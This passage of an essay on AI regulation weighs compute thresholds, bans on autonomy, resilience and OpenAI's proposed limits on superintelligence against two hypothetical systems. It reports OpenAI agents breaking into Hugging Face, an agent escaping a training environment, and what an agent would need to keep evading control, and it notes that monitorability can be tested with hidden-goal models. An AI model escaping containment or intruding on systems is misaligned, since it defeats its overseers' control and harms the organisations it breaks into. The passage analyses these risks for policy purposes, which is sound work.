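A rule can fail by missing a dangerous system or by burdening a harmless one. Two more invented systems help test for both failures. The first is a flaw-finder that runs unattended. Its developer trained it with 10²⁴ operations solely to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The second is a reading assistant built on the American developer's very large model. It can discuss nearly any subject, but it only reads documents its user supplies and answers questions about them.

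The EU's rules for advanced models would probably not cover the flaw-finder. It generates code, which the Commission counts as text, and it used ten times the indicative amount of computing. But if it does only one kind of task well, it is not a general-purpose model, and the Commission can designate only general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. SB 53 would not cover it because the model is too small and was not designed for general use, and either reason would be enough. OpenAI's Critical level would apply to it, but only if OpenAI had built it.

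The reading assistant causes fewer difficulties. A small company selling it in the EU would have to do little more than tell users they were talking to AI. The model's developer would still have all the systemic-risk duties, even if no other product used the model. Those duties could still be useful, because another company could soon put the same model in a harness with tools.

### Restricting autonomy itself

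Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risk to people grows with a system's autonomy. They published the paper seventeen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They rank systems by autonomy, from those whose output has no effect on what a program does next to those that can write and run new code without fixed limits. They oppose building the last kind and argue that systems that leave people some control can provide many of the benefits with less danger.

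A ban of this kind would cover the unattended flaw-finder, whatever its size or breadth, but not the reading assistant. It would also have covered agents like those in the July breach while they were still in testing, which a rule about products on sale might not have done.

The flaw-finder's owner could get round the ban by approving each step. The system would then be only partly autonomous, but just as harmful in the hands of a criminal. The ban could also stop useful work. The Dublin firm might let its agent write and run its own code freely for a week on a sealed copy of a website, with a programmer reviewing the result before anything went live. The agent could do little harm if the seal held, though the July breach is a warning that the seal needs testing too. Autonomy is a better guide to danger when a regulator also considers what an agent can reach.

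### Regulating use and strengthening defences

Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that AGI is a milestone, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that a system's danger depends less on its abilities than on the power people give it, and that organisations usually hand over power slowly. They favour resilience, which means preparing society to prevent, withstand and recover from harm wherever it comes from. They are wary of restricting who may build powerful models because that would concentrate control in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed.

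Resilience works against the flaw-finder without anyone having to classify it. A company that repairs its software promptly is safer from narrow agents, general agents and human attackers. Hugging Face detected the July attack and disclosed it before OpenAI had traced the source, which supports this approach. The reading assistant would face no special burden.

The approach is weaker against harm that starts inside a developer's laboratory. Nobody had deployed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so rules on how customers use AI would not have applied to them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that limiting what systems can reach and monitoring them closely is ordinary good engineering, which laboratories should practise as much as banks. That answers the July case, but some authority would then have to inspect laboratories, and a compute threshold is useful for choosing which to inspect first.

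Defenders also need time to update their software. If systems that find flaws improve faster than hospitals and town councils can install updates, resilience will protect only the best-run organisations.

### Limits for general and superhuman systems

The argument for a special threshold is that some dangers require both breadth and autonomy. An agent that could only process invoices would soon stop if it escaped its owner's control. To keep evading control, an agent would have to obtain money and computers, deal with people, write software and change its plans when someone blocked them. The flaw-finder could do immense damage, but it could not do all of these things.

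OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, similar to the one for atomic energy, to inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing. It opposed licences and audits for models well below the threshold. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman returned to the idea in a post asking AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can be relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*).

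They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

$$\mathrm{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in a test text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. If that probability rose to 1/4, the perplexity would fall to 4. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has begun publishing its scores.

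Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, provided everyone uses the same text and the same adjustment for how models divide it into tokens. But it is a poor measure of what an agent can do. Astra's score on ARC Prize's games depended heavily on the harness, even though its network, and therefore its perplexity, stayed the same. Perplexity also has no obvious human equivalent, because people do not normally assign probabilities to every next word. This makes it awkward to use for a limit defined relative to people. OpenAI proposes to use other evaluations alongside it.

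The criterion for the first threshold is more promising. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that this criterion would focus on monitorability, or whether people can still follow what a model is doing. A developer could test this by having one team train a model to pursue a hidden goal and another try to detect it. The test concerns control directly, so the two sides would not need to agree on how intelligent the model was.

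A limit based on perplexity would not cover the flaw-finder, which might predict ordinary prose badly. It could also restrict the model behind the reading assistant, even if that assistant had few tools. Altman and Brockman could answer that once such a model exists, giving it tools only requires software. That answer has some force, because a harness can quickly change what an agent can do.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a closed training environment, and says this had "a real competitive cost". It is reasonable for OpenAI to want competitors bound by the same rules, but its commercial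 interest is a reason not to let it write them alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the same day for legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

### Who checks the numbers

These approaches can work together because they apply at different times. A developer can estimate how much computing a model will need before training it, so a regulator can use the estimate to decide whom to watch. Tests for dangerous capabilities can begin once the model exists, and they can catch the flaw-finder if the rule also covers small and narrow models. Permissions matter when someone deploys an agent, and the Dublin firm and its customers know far more about them than the American developer does.

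Each approach depends on information that developers and their customers hold. An open letter to EU leaders, whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, objects that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. According to Uuk, the letter calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing and test results, and to be ready to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Without such checks, a developer that underestimated the computing used in its training run could stay below a threshold without anyone noticing. Similarly, a developer that chose its own tests could use the results to claim it had built AGI.
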